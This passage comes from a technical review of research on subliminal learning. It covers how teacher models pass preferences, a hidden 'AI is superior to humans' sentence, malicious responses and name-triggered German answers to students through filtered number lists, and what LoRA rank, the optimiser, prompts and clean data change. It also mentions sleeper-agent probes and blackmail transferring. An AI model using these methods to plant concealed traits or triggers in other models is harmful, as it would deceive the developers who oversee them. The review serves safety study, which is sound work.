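Here *x* is a request for numbers, *s* is a system prompt, and *h* is the residual stream at a given layer, in the original model (*h*₀) or the student (*h*ₛ). The first vector is the average effect of the system prompt, and the second is the average effect of fine-tuning. The requests never mention animals, so neither vector depends on asking the model about cats.

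Blank and colleagues trained the students, copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, with LoRA on 10,000 lists of numbers. During the first 1,000 training steps, they repeatedly measured the cosine similarity between the teacher's vector and the student's shift so far, averaged over layers. The similarity rose steadily for every trait, but stayed near 0.1 for a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt.

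This control shows that training on arbitrary numbers doesn't produce the direction. But the prompts for different animals have almost the same wording, so the vectors might match only because they all reflect an enthusiastic system prompt. To check, the researchers subtracted the average vector across all traits from each vector. Each student's vector was still similar to its own teacher's, and its similarity to other teachers' vectors was typically close to zero.

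### Adding and removing the vectors

Similar directions need not have the same effect, so Blank and colleagues also ran four interventions.

| Vector | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | Remove it from the prompted teacher while it writes numbers | Students acquire almost none of the trait |
| Teacher's | Add it to the original model, without the system prompt, while it writes numbers | Students acquire the trait |
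| Student's | Add it to the original model while it answers questions | The model shows the trait without fine-tuning |
| Student's | Undo the student's shift along it while it answers questions | Over half of the trait behaviour disappears |

The last intervention leaves most of the student's activations alone. If *v̂* is the student's vector scaled to length 1, it replaces *h*ₛ with

$$h_S-\big[(h_S-h_0)\cdot\hat v\big]\,\hat v$$

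The student then has the same component along *v̂* as the original model, and keeps whatever else it learned.

These tests are much better evidence of inheritance than a high CKA score, because they link the direction to the behaviour in both models. They gave similar results when the teacher wrote code or paraphrases, and when Blank and colleagues used fine-tuning instead of a prompt to make the teacher like cats. Students of the fine-tuned teacher chose cats in only 19.2% of answers. Adding their vector to the original model produced 58% of that preference, and removing it from the students eliminated more than 80% of it.

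However, "a single vector" is an approximation. The researchers chose the layer and strength separately for each test. For Qwen, they took the teacher's vector from layer 23 in one test and layer 20 in another, and they took the student's vector from layer 10 and applied it at every layer. Even then, adding the student's vector to Qwen reproduced only part of the preference for cats, and removing it did not eliminate the preference.

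The teacher's vector also captures only part of the system prompt's effect on the numbers. Without the prompt, Qwen's average loss on the cat-loving teacher's numbers was 0.727 nats per token. The prompt lowered this loss by 0.141, while adding the vector lowered it by 0.045, about a third as much.

### Which traits transfer, and to which models

If the student learns a vector, a trait should transfer only when its vector can change the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues tested this on 16 animals by steering the original model with each teacher's vector and separately training a student on that teacher's numbers. In Qwen, the steering effect correlated with the student's final preference at 0.752. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, steering had no effect and the preference did not transfer. Steering worked well for peacocks, but the student acquired the preference only after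 ten passes through the data instead of two.

The correlation may also arise because some animals are easier to get a model to name, whatever the method. Zur and colleagues had already found that prompting with numbers tends to work for the same animals as subliminal learning.

Blank and colleagues found stronger evidence by steering teachers with random vectors and with randomly chosen features from a sparse autoencoder, then training students on the numbers those teachers generated. Within 1,000 steps, the students' shifts had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with these vectors, but the students showed no recognisable trait. A student can therefore inherit a direction without any change that a behavioural test would detect.

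Blank and colleagues use the same idea to explain why traits rarely pass between different models. Adding a cat vector to a model makes it more likely to mention cats, and the corresponding vector would do the same in any other model. The vector also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, but those changes are specific to that model. Filtering removes the mentions of cats and leaves only the changes to the numbers.

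The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, with ten traits. Adding a model's own trait vector made it better at predicting numbers it had written under the corresponding prompt. But adding OLMo's vector made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. This suggests that training OLMo on those numbers would not push it along its own trait direction. Consistent with this, students trained on numbers from the other model's cat, dog and tiger teachers gained at most 1.3 percentage points in preference for the teacher's animal. Two variants of OLMo-3-7B, which share an origin, did get better at predicting each other's numbers when their own vectors were added.

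*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* provides further evidence that the signal is specific to each model. The researchers added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. This should weaken any link between cats and numbers that the model learned from human text, but the preference transferred 1.9 times as strongly in Gemma-2B and 1.3 times as strongly in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers tried only one way of adding the noise.

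### When researchers choose the vector themselves

With a prompted teacher, researchers have to estimate the vector. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) avoided this by using a vector to create the teacher's bias. They trained the vector to make a model produce a target, either an animal's name or a sentence such as "AI is superior to humans". They then added the vector to the residual stream at every position, across a range of layers, while the model wrote random three-digit numbers.

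The student's activations shifted in the direction of this vector, and the shift was largest around the layers where the researchers had steered the teacher. When they moved the steered range to later layers, the peak in the student moved later too. When they subtracted the vector instead of adding it, the student's shift generally reversed. The shift also appeared on everyday questions unrelated to the numbers or the target.

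The match between layers is unusually specific evidence of inheritance. A student that had learned only to like owls could have stored the preference at any depth, so the match must come from the teacher's numbers.

Morgulis and Hewitt also tried to recover the vector from the numbers alone. They froze the original model and trained one new vector, along with its strength and the range of layers where it applied, to predict the teacher's numbers. Averaged over nine animals, the cosine similarity between the recovered and original vectors ranged from 0.52 in Llama-3.2-3B to 0.75 in DeepSeek-7B. In Qwen, the similarity was 0.97 for the sentence about AI but 0.16 for one about the world ending. Adding the recovered vector while Qwen answered neutral questions, such as "Who are you?", could make it write the hidden sentence.

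The recovery method assumes that the bias is a single vector added equally across neighbouring layers, which was true here by design. In preliminary experiments, the method failed on numbers generated by prompted teachers.

### Why recovery needs so many examples

Subliminal learning usually takes about 10,000 examples or more, which is odd if numbers encode a vector this precisely. Chen, Ding and colleagues (*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, 2026) investigated this with steered teachers and students in which only a single vector could be trained. One student learned from the tokens the teacher had sampled, as in text distillation, and another learned from the teacher's full probabilities at the same positions, as in logit distillation.

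The student trained on the teacher's probabilities recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists, while the student trained only on tokens was still well short of that after tens of thousands. A few hundred lists therefore cover enough situations to identify the vector, and learning it from tokens is harder because sampling is random.

Yet the first training step was almost the same for both students, and for both it pointed in a direction quite different from the teacher's vector. To see why, let Δ be the teacher's vector and *J* the derivatives of the logits with respect to an added vector. For a small Δ, the first step points along

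$$F\Delta,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}\big[J^{\top}HJ\big]$$

where *H* is the matrix that converts small changes in logits into changes in probabilities. This is the one-step theorem for subliminal learning, with the added vector as the only trainable weights. The matrix *F*, called the Fisher information matrix, measures how much a push in each direction changes the model's predictions about numbers. It magnifies the parts of Δ that affect the numbers strongly and shrinks the rest.

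Suppose Δ has a component of 1 in a direction that *F* scales by 1, and a component of 3 in a direction that *F* scales by 0.01. The first step then points along (1, 0.03), whose cosine similarity with (1, 3) is 0.34. More examples give a better estimate of (1, 0.03), but they don't bring it closer to (1, 3).

More training steps do. If *F* multiplies a direction by λ and the learning rate is η, the share of the teacher's component that the student has recovered after *k* steps is

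$$1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k$$

In the example, with η = 1, the student recovers the first component immediately and 63% of the second after 100 steps. Its vector is then about (1, 1.9), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the teacher's.

Sampling *N* tokens adds random error to the gradient, with a variance of about λ/*N* in each direction. Continued training effectively divides the gradient by λ, which restores the teacher's component but also raises the variance of the error to 1/(*N*λ). In the example, the error in the second component eventually has ten times the standard deviation of the error in the first. A student that stops training early therefore misses the components that barely affect the numbers, but training for too long fills those components with noise.

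This predicts that students should train for longer when they have more data. With 500 lists, the error was smallest after 100 steps and then rose. Each time Chen and colleagues doubled the data, the best stopping point came later, at 190, 330, 560 and 880 steps. Sampling more answers to the same 500 prompts helped as much as adding new prompts, which is further evidence that noise is the limiting factor.

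They also corrected the first step directly, using a procedure called Fisher whitening. It multiplies the gradient *g* by a partial inverse of *F*:

$$(F+\gamma I)^{-\alpha/2}\,g$$

The exponent α sets how strongly the correction undoes the distortion, and γ keeps it from amplifying directions in which *F* is almost zero too much. Whitening brought the first step closer to the teacher's vector for all five animals tested. This supports the explanation, but the procedure can't be used to discover an unknown trait, because Chen and colleagues chose α and γ by comparing the result with the vector they were trying to recover.

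The account covers only steered teachers, and it assumes that *F* stays roughly constant during training. It is still unknown whether noise also explains how much data is needed when the teacher is prompted.

### Drift towards the biased prompt

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* describes a similar build-up of weak signals with prompted teachers. It uses the log-linear formula of Aden-Ali and colleagues, in which each system prompt *s* has a vector φ(*s*) that helps determine the probability of every response. The trait direction *d* is the difference between φ for the biased prompt and the average φ for neutral prompts. The student's drift is how far fine-tuning has moved its behaviour under the default prompt along that direction:

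$$\big\langle \phi_{\theta}(s_{\text{default}})-\phi_{\theta_0}(s_{\text{default}}),\,d\big\rangle$$

where θ₀ and θ are the student's weights before and during training. The accompanying theorem splits the total drift into a signal from the teacher's bias and a remainder, and concludes that drift is positive if the signal outweighs the remainder. That much follows from the definitions, so the experiments have to show that the signal does outweigh it.

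An example's score is how much the biased prompt raises its probability. This score only weakly predicted the effect of training on that example for one step, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. The researchers then grouped examples by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. A group's average score correlated with its student's drift at 0.77 to 0.85. Part of this increase is expected, because averaging removes much of the variation between examples.

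They also added a penalty that applied whenever drift left a narrow range around zero. In Qwen, the penalty reduced the preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7% and malicious responses from 29.5% to 6.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. In Llama, several preferences hardly transferred even without the penalty, although the students did drift. For example, one student drifted clearly towards whales but chose them in only 0.6% of answers.

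The results also show that a poor match at the start of training can't be the only reason transfer between models fails. Some students trained on another model's numbers, using only the examples that scored highest under the student's own biased prompt. In five of six comparisons for owls, these examples had higher average scores than those used when teacher and student were the same model. The students still chose owls at most 2.1% of the time, compared with 6.8% to 29.3% for same-model transfer.

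This account also refers to a direction, but the researchers calculate drift from output probabilities, not from the residual stream. Limiting drift therefore constrains the student's behaviour fairly directly, so we can't tell from its success where in the network the trait is stored.

### The dispute over prompted teachers

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* compared students of prompted and steered teachers in Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and reached a different conclusion from Blank and colleagues. To make a cat vector, the researchers asked the model "Tell me about cat", recorded its activations as it began its reply, and subtracted their average over 55 animals. They added this vector at a single layer to create the steered teacher. The prompted teacher received the usual instruction to love cats.

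Students of both teachers came to prefer cats. In students of the steered teacher, the average change in activations closely matched the cat vector at the layer where the researchers had applied it. Students of the prompted teacher showed only a slight similarity to the vector, in the last few layers. When the researchers froze the model and trained a single vector on the numbers, the vector reliably transferred the preference from the steered teacher's numbers but not from the prompted teacher's. They conclude that the numbers encode both the teacher's bias and how it was applied, and that a prompt is too complicated for a single vector to imitate.

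This challenges Blank and colleagues directly, because their main experiments used prompted teachers. But the two studies looked for different vectors. Blank and colleagues used the shift that the system prompt causes while the model handles requests for numbers. The other study's cat vector represents cats as a topic of conversation, and the researchers never added it to the prompted teacher. A student could match its teacher's shift without matching the cat vector.

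The studies also measured the student in different places. Blank and colleagues averaged over the request or used the start of the reply, while the other team averaged over the numbers in the reply. Most of the models were different, and Blank and colleagues scaled the LoRA update four times as much. Any of these differences could explain the missing peak.

They don't so easily explain why a vector trained directly on prompted data fails. That test doesn't depend on a choice of reference vector, and Morgulis and Hewitt got the same result with a method that could use many layers. Perhaps the vector that best predicts the numbers is not the one that carries the preference. In Blank and colleagues' data, about two thirds of the prompt's effect on the loss remained after they added the teacher's vector. A vector trained only to reduce the loss may mostly fit that remainder. LoRA can learn both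 the remainder and the preference, so the preference might still appear as an average shift in a LoRA student.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* supports the view that prompted data is best described by a prompt. In theory, given unlimited unfiltered data, no other system prompt predicts a prompted teacher's responses as well as the one that produced them. The method trains 128 artificial token embeddings in place of the system prompt, then asks the model to put them into words. In 18 of 20 runs on animal preferences, the resulting prompt named the right animal. On average, these prompts closed about three quarters of the gap in loss between Qwen's default prompt and the teacher's original prompt.

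The most recent test with prompted teachers supports Blank and colleagues. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes text and images, and trained students on 100,000 lists of numbers. They averaged each student's change in activations over its input text. The resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.63 with the shift caused by the teacher's system prompt, and the student had moved about 26% of the way along that shift.

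After they subtracted the part common to all traits, the similarity was 0.31 with the student's own teacher and −0.15 with other teachers. The negative value is expected because the teachers' centred vectors add up to zero, so a student vector that resembles one of them will tend to point away from the others. A similarity of 0.31 is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the two vectors are still about 72 degrees apart.

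Training on numbers had shifted the students' representations of unrelated pictures towards pictures of their trait. When Amjith and colleagues added the vector, a student's average change, to the original model, its representations shifted in the same direction, about twice as far as the student's. When they used the altered model as the text encoder of an image generator, the share of pictures showing cats rose by 7.2 percentage points.

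On balance, students of prompted teachers seem to acquire part of their teacher's shift, and this part influences their behaviour, but they probably acquire something else as well. A direct test would measure both kinds of cat vector in the same students, over the requests and the replies. Researchers could also train a single vector on a prompted teacher's full probabilities. If the vector still failed to transfer the preference, sampling noise could not be the reason.

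### From a direction to a circuit

These students can inherit something less specific than the teacher's preference. Amjith and colleagues also trained students on numbers from teachers that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named cats in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. Students of teachers that hated owls or the colour crimson rarely named these as favourites, but the students' representations of pictures still shifted towards them. The direction seems to encode the topic more reliably than the teacher's attitude to it.

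A direction is also small, consisting of 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B. The base model already contains the machinery that turns a shift towards cats into an answer about cats, and the teacher and student share it because they both start from that model. The model has no such machinery for the random vectors, so the student learns the direction but it produces no recognisable behaviour.

A circuit has to respond differently to different inputs, as an induction circuit does when it finds the right token to copy. Adding the same vector to every input might strengthen or suppress such a circuit, but it can't supply the attention pattern of an attention head the model lacks.

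Blank and colleagues found this limit in the small digit classifier that learns from auxiliary outputs. They froze the student's weight matrices and trained only its biases, which add a constant vector at each layer. Accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing, although students learn to recognise digits when all their weights are trained. Subliminal learning can therefore transfer abilities that need more than a constant shift, at least in small networks. To test whether it can transfer a circuit in a language model, researchers would need a teacher that had developed a circuit absent from the shared base model, and would then look for the same heads in its student.

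## What does subliminal transfer depend on?

Even when the student and teacher share a starting point, whether a trait transfers can depend on the amount of data, the number of weights the student can change, the optimiser and the wording of the system prompt. Nief and colleagues concluded from this sensitivity that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, but it also occurred in later experiments without LoRA when the student had enough data.

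### LoRA rank

Nief and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each on 10,000 lists of numbers from a teacher with a preference for one animal. They used LoRA and varied the rank, which limits how many directions each weight matrix can be updated in, from 1 to 512. The original model named wolves in 8.9% of answers. Students of the teacher with a preference for wolves named them in 50.4% of answers at rank 32, but only 10.3% at rank 512. The preference for cats peaked at rank 8, and the preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank.

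The weak transfer at low ranks came from the learning rate, which was the same for every rank. Each entry of the update *BA* is a sum of *r* products, where *r* is the rank, so a given learning rate changes the weight matrix less when *r* is small. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison for cats in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* and found the same rise and fall. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank increased. Students trained on 25,800 lists chose cats in 87% of answers at rank 1 and 3% after full fine-tuning.

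The learning rates were chosen to give the strongest transfer, which favours finding an effect. When the rates were instead chosen to best predict unseen lists, transfer still fell with rank for cats and dolphins but was low at every rank for owls and dogs.

Feng and colleagues think a low rank helps because it regularises the student, meaning that it limits how freely the student can fit its training data. At rank 1, *B* is a single column *b* and *A* a single row *a*ᵀ, so the update changes a layer's output for input *x* by

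$$(ba^{\top})x=(a\cdot x)\,b$$

The update can only add one fixed vector *b*, in an amount that depends on the input. This is similar to the steering vector that Blank and colleagues found in their students. A student with a less constrained update can memorise individual lists instead.

If this is right, other kinds of regularisation should also help, and they do. A rank-128 student trained on 10,000 lists chose cats in 0% of answers. When Feng and colleagues shrank its LoRA weights slightly after every training step, it chose cats in 78% of answers, and a single direction made up most of the update.

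Tuning the learning rate also weakens one piece of evidence for the steering-vector account. Blank and colleagues had found that neither steering nor subliminal learning could give a model a preference for rabbits or frogs. But both preferences transferred strongly at rank 1 with a tuned learning rate. A trait that fails to transfer in one set-up may therefore transfer in another.

More complex traits can need more directions. In the digit classifier that learns from auxiliary outputs, accuracy rose with rank up to about 16. In Qwen3.5-9B, the hidden rule "answer in French when a question contains a female name" transferred best at ranks 3 to 8 and did not transfer under full fine-tuning.

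Feng and colleagues also tested letter counting. Their teacher had learned to count letters with 93% accuracy, compared with 10% for the base model. Students trained on its answers to ordinary instructions became better at counting than control students, although they improved only about half as much with full fine-tuning. Researchers could use an ability like this to test whether a circuit transfers, but Feng and colleagues didn't compare how the teacher and students count.

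### Full fine-tuning and the amount of data

Full fine-tuning on about 10,000 lists from prompted teachers usually fails to transfer the teacher's trait. Blank and colleagues found no transfer in Qwen, Llama or OLMo, consistent with Nief and colleagues' result. Feng and colleagues showed that this failure is largely due to too little data. With 500,000 lists, the preference for cats transferred strongly at every LoRA rank they tested and under full fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning on a million lists from an owl-loving teacher, a student chose owls in 86% of its answers.

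The students needed many different lists. High-rank students trained for 40 passes over 10,000 lists chose cats less often than those trained for two passes over 25,800. The students given 10,000 lists had memorised them within a few passes. More varied data also had a large effect on the LoRA students of Amjith and colleagues. Their representations of unrelated pictures moved 0.8% of the way towards those of pictures of the trait after training on 10,000 lists, and 5.4% of the way after 100,000.

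Full fine-tuning on 10,000 lists is enough to transfer a preference for owls, cats or dogs when the teacher's bias comes from an added vector instead of a prompt. Blank and colleagues measured how well students of these teachers learned the vector and found a cosine similarity above 0.3 for every trait under full fine-tuning, compared with above 0.5 for LoRA. They suggest that full fine-tuning fails with prompted teachers because the student learns the vector too weakly for the preference to show.

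The owl student trained on a million lists supports a version of this. Its update was spread over thousands of directions, and the strongest direction in each weight matrix produced almost no preference by itself. But when Feng and colleagues kept the two strongest directions and scaled them to the size of the full update, the student chose owls in 77% of answers. The trait was therefore present in a few directions, but they made up only a small part of the update.

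Subliminal learning is not purely an artifact of LoRA. It also occurs in small digit classifiers when all their weights are trained, and in language models fully fine-tuned on enough data. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but these are weaker evidence either way because OpenAI doesn't disclose its method, which could be LoRA. Nearly all of the results fit the narrower claim that LoRA makes subliminal learning much easier when data is limited.

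### The optimiser

Most of these experiments used Adam, an adaptive optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the same learning rate to every weight. Blank and colleagues found that students trained with SGD could fit the numbers as well as students trained with Adam, but didn't acquire the preference for cats.

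Blank and colleagues trace SGD's failure to a small share of LoRA weights with very large gradients. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 10, and training becomes unstable if any weight moves more than 0.001 in a step. SGD then needs a learning rate of 0.0001 or less, so a weight with a gradient of 0.01 moves by at most a millionth. Adam would move both weights by about 0.001. If the evidence about cats is spread over many weights with small gradients, SGD will hardly learn it. When Blank and colleagues froze the tenth of the weights with the largest gradients and gave all the others the same scale, the student acquired the preference, which supports this explanation.

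Nief and colleagues, however, found that tuned SGD worked about as well as Adam. Blank and colleagues could not replicate this result with the same settings. Feng and colleagues found that whether SGD works again depends on the data. Over 4,500 training steps, Adam transferred the preference from both 100,000 different lists and 10,000 repeated lists, but SGD transferred it only from the 100,000 different lists.

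An adaptive optimiser therefore helps but is not necessary. It is still unclear why SGD worked for Nief and colleagues with only 10,000 lists. They found that generating a new dataset with a different random seed changed the strength of transfer much more than retraining on the same data did, so differences between the datasets could be part of the reason.

### The prompt the student trained with

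Nief and colleagues trained their student models with Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The preference the students had picked up from their teacher mostly disappeared when the researchers tested them with a prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT. The table shows how often students of the teacher that preferred wolves named wolves.

| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 |
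|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 16.8% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 36.0% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The rates in the second row probably come mostly from the ChatGPT prompt, since students trained with an empty system prompt scored about the same when tested with the ChatGPT prompt. The last two rows show that a student can have an almost total preference under one prompt and no visible preference under another.

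The best prompt also depends on the animal. When the training and test prompts called the model Claude, the preference for wolves reached 75.8%, but the preference for cats didn't transfer. A prompt of meaningless sentences worked well for eagles and hardly at all for wolves. Some low scores may understate the transfer, because Feng and colleagues found that many students answer "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but still mention the teacher's animal in everyday answers.

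Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA update on and off at individual tokens to find out where the preference arises. Switching it on only at the word "Qwen", and only in the MLPs in the first half of the layers, recovered most of the effect. Switching it on everywhere else produced very little. They also copied the output of these early MLPs into the original model while it processed the ChatGPT prompt. This reproduced the preference at various earlier tokens but not at the last token before the answer, so later attention heads probably have to attend to the copied output. In students trained with an empty system prompt, the effect came from the formatting tokens that appear in every conversation.

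The rank-1 formula suggests how this could work. If *a* · *x* is large at the word "Qwen" and small elsewhere, the student adds the vector *b* mainly at that word, and attention carries the effect to the answer. This is compatible with the average shifts that Blank and colleagues measured, because an average over a whole prompt doesn't show whether the student adds a little at every token or a lot at one.

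### Random numbers without a teacher

A teacher isn't necessary for numbers to change a model's preferences. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, made 19,990 training examples in which the replies were uniform random numbers from 0 to 999. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on all of them, then gave every number in the replies a score:

$$s_i=\nabla\ell_i\cdot u$$

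Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the training loss on number *i*, and *u* is the gradient for answering "elephant" to questions about favourite animals, minus the average gradient for 16 other animals. A positive score means a small training step on that number should push the model towards answering "elephant".

When the model trains on all the numbers, these pushes roughly cancel, and it chooses elephants about as often as before. Long and Paulo then trained fresh copies of the original model on the same data but masked some numbers from the loss, so the copies still read those numbers but didn't learn to predict them. Masking the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants raised the elephant rate from 17% to 80%. Masking the 27% that pushed hardest towards elephants reduced it to almost zero, and masking numbers at random had no clear effect.

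The effect didn't depend on a few special numbers. Long and Paulo sorted the numbers into ten groups by score and masked one group at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily across the groups, from 1% when they masked the most pro-elephant group to 50% when they masked the most anti-elephant one. Similar masking worked for most other animals, though it hardly changed the rate for polar bears.

Uniform random numbers contain no information about elephants. The researchers introduce that information by using the student's own gradients to choose what to mask, so the link between a number and an animal must lie in the student's weights. The most effective numbers differed between models, even those trained with the same recipe but different random seeds or data orders, so the links result largely from chance differences in training.

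This helps explain why shared starting weights matter, since a student with different starting weights has different links. But the experiment doesn't show that teachers' lists work through the same numbers that Long and Paulo's scores pick out. The results are preliminary, and the method works best on models that treat a multi-digit number as a single token.

### When clean data strengthens the effect

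Adding data from an unbiased teacher should normally dilute a trait, and Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer almost disappeared when a quarter of the data came from such a teacher. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite when something in the prompt distinguished the biased examples from the clean ones.

Clarke and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the teacher and instructed it to answer only in German. It wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and students trained only on them never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, students answered in German in 72% of conversations that mentioned Michael and in none of the others.

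Longer training doesn't explain this, because students trained on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps still never answered in German. Even 100,000 lists from the German teacher, without clean data, produced at most 4% German answers. The effect also depended on the name, and disappeared when the researchers removed all names from the prompts.

They explain the result with a regression model, in which the student attributes its German partly to the task of continuing numbers, with weight *w*, and partly to the name, with weight *t*. The student minimises

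$$n_p(1-w-t)^2+(a+n_c)\,w^2+c\,t^2$$

The first term covers the *nₚ* biased examples, which contain both the task and the name. The *n*𝒸 clean examples contain the task without German, so they penalise *w*. The constants *a* and *c* stand for regularisation, and *a* is much smaller because the model has many features to recognise the task by and only one name. The minimum is at

$$t=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+n_c}}$$

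Clarke and colleagues illustrate the model with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With 5,000 biased examples and no clean ones, *t* is 0.03, because the student attributes the German almost entirely to the task. It therefore doesn't tend to speak German in a conversation without number lists. With 100,000 clean examples, *t* rises to 0.76. The clean examples are evidence that the task alone doesn't call for German, so the student attributes more of the German to the name.

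This also explains two other findings. General instruction data involves a different task, so it doesn't penalise *w*, and replacing all the clean lists with it reduced the German rate to zero. And if no name separates the two kinds of data, clean examples contradict biased ones, as in Schrodi and colleagues' experiment. However, the model fails when there is no clean data. It then limits *t* to about 0.03 regardless of the number of biased examples, but Gemma-3-4B learned the trait from 50,000 or more biased examples alone.

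The effect isn't specific to subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give outdated bird names to a user called Michael, using names from an 1838 book instead of a teacher's answers. Adding training examples that gave modern bird names to other users raised the share of answers to Michael that took on a nineteenth-century persona from 8.1% to 71.9%. In the German experiment, Gemma students acquired the trait at every LoRA rank from 1 to 64 and under full fine-tuning, though most fully fine-tuned students lost it later in training. LoRA students trained with plain SGD never acquired it.

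### Ordinary large-scale training

Developers commonly use full fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of examples. The dataset for DeepSeek-R1's students, for instance, was within the range of sizes where Feng and colleagues found transfer without LoRA. Full fine-tuning therefore doesn't rule out subliminal learning. But all the lists in those experiments came from one teacher with one strong preference, and a normal training set is much more varied. Developers also usually choose learning rates for performance, and rates chosen this way gave little transfer for owls and dogs. We don't yet know how often subliminal learning matters in practice.

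Subliminal transfer seems most plausible when a developer distils several specialised versions of a base model into a new copy of that base, because the teachers and student then start from the same weights. Clarke and colleagues point out that one specialist's subject could act as the trigger for an unwanted trait, with the other specialists' answers serving as clean data. The student might then show the trait only on that subject. They haven't tested this, and their language-model experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

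Large datasets seem to allow only weak transfer between models with different initial weights. After training on a million lists from a Qwen teacher that favored cats, a Llama student named cats in a few percent of answers, compared with 57% to 80% for Qwen students. Date confusion and blackmail transferred much more clearly in Google DeepMind's Gemini experiment, but probably through meaningful traces in the answers rather than accidental links between tokens.

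Developers also can't judge a dataset's effect from a single training run, because the same lists can produce no preference or a very strong one, depending on the rank, the learning rate and the other data. A more reliable test would use the planned training mixture and settings, then check the student with both new system prompts and subjects and those used in training.

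## Which findings about a teacher can be reused on its student?

Probes and sparse autoencoders often keep working when researchers move them between models that share pretrained weights. Steering vectors transfer less reliably, and researchers usually have to find circuits again in the student. Nearly all the direct tests compare a base model with its own fine-tuned version. In text distillation, those two models are the student before and after training, so the tests are better evidence about reusing findings from the student's starting model than from its teacher.

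### Probes

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examines four of the Qwen and Llama students that DeepSeek trained on R1's text. Tsatsos trained a probe to detect harmful requests on each student's base model and applied it unchanged to the student. The probes' AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, was 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the students. On prompts from other sources, it changed by −0.015 to +0.042.

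Meanwhile, the direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees. The probes could still work because a probe computes *w*·*x* + *b*, which doesn't change when *x* moves perpendicular to *w*. If the two kinds of request formed round clouds and a rotation by θ were the only source of error, a probe would keep cos θ of the separation between them, or 82% to 86%. The probes kept 88% to 98%. A low cosine similarity between two models' directions is therefore a poor reason to discard a probe.

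The threshold for raising an alarm is less robust. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound harmful, when run on the base models, and 38% to 68% when run on the distilled students.

Whether a finding can be reused also depends on which model the student started from. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the 70-billion-parameter Llama student started from an instruction-tuned model, not a base model, so a probe for that student should come from the instruction-tuned one. Tsatsos also describes earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger. Directions that detected the trigger in one sleeper agent also worked in others with the same base model, but not in those with a different one.

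If teacher and student have different pretrained weights, researchers need a map between their activations. They can run both models on the same unlabelled text and fit a linear map in each direction:

$$h_S\approx M h_T+b,\qquad h_T\approx N h_S+c$$

Here *h*_T and *h*_S are the teacher's and student's activations. Substituting the second formula into a teacher probe *w* gives

$$w\cdot h_T\approx (N^{\top}w)\cdot h_S+w\cdot c$$

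so the probe's weights in the student are *N*ᵀ*w*. A steering vector *v* is a difference between two activations, so the offset *b* cancels and the vector becomes *Mv*.

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between six models from four families, using rotations fitted on 600 unlabelled sentences. They didn't choose these models as teacher–student pairs. On three tasks where the label depends only on the prompt, such as whether a request is unsafe, the moved probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUC of probes trained on the target model. The moved probes used the mean difference between the two classes, which transferred better than logistic regression tuned on the source model.

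Probes for the model's own behaviour did worse. Alpman and Altun tested probes for sycophancy, where the label is whether the model changes its answer to agree with the user. AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for mean-difference probes and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic probes. This is partly because the teacher and student give in on different prompts, so a probe can correctly predict the teacher's behaviour and still be wrong about the student's.

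More flexible maps predicted the target's activations better but transferred probes less well. Ridge regression, for example, shrinks directions that vary little in neutral text, and some of the information a probe needs may lie in those directions. It is therefore better to judge a map by how well the moved probe works than by how well the map predicts activations. On the four main tasks, a moved probe was only as good as a new probe trained on 4 to 57 labelled examples from the target model. If the original labelled data is still available, retraining is usually the better choice.

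How well a probe transfers can also depend on the token position it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that authorship probes transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss when they read the tokens of the text itself. At the final position, where the model forms its answer, authorship was harder to decode after post-training in four of six model families.

### Steering vectors

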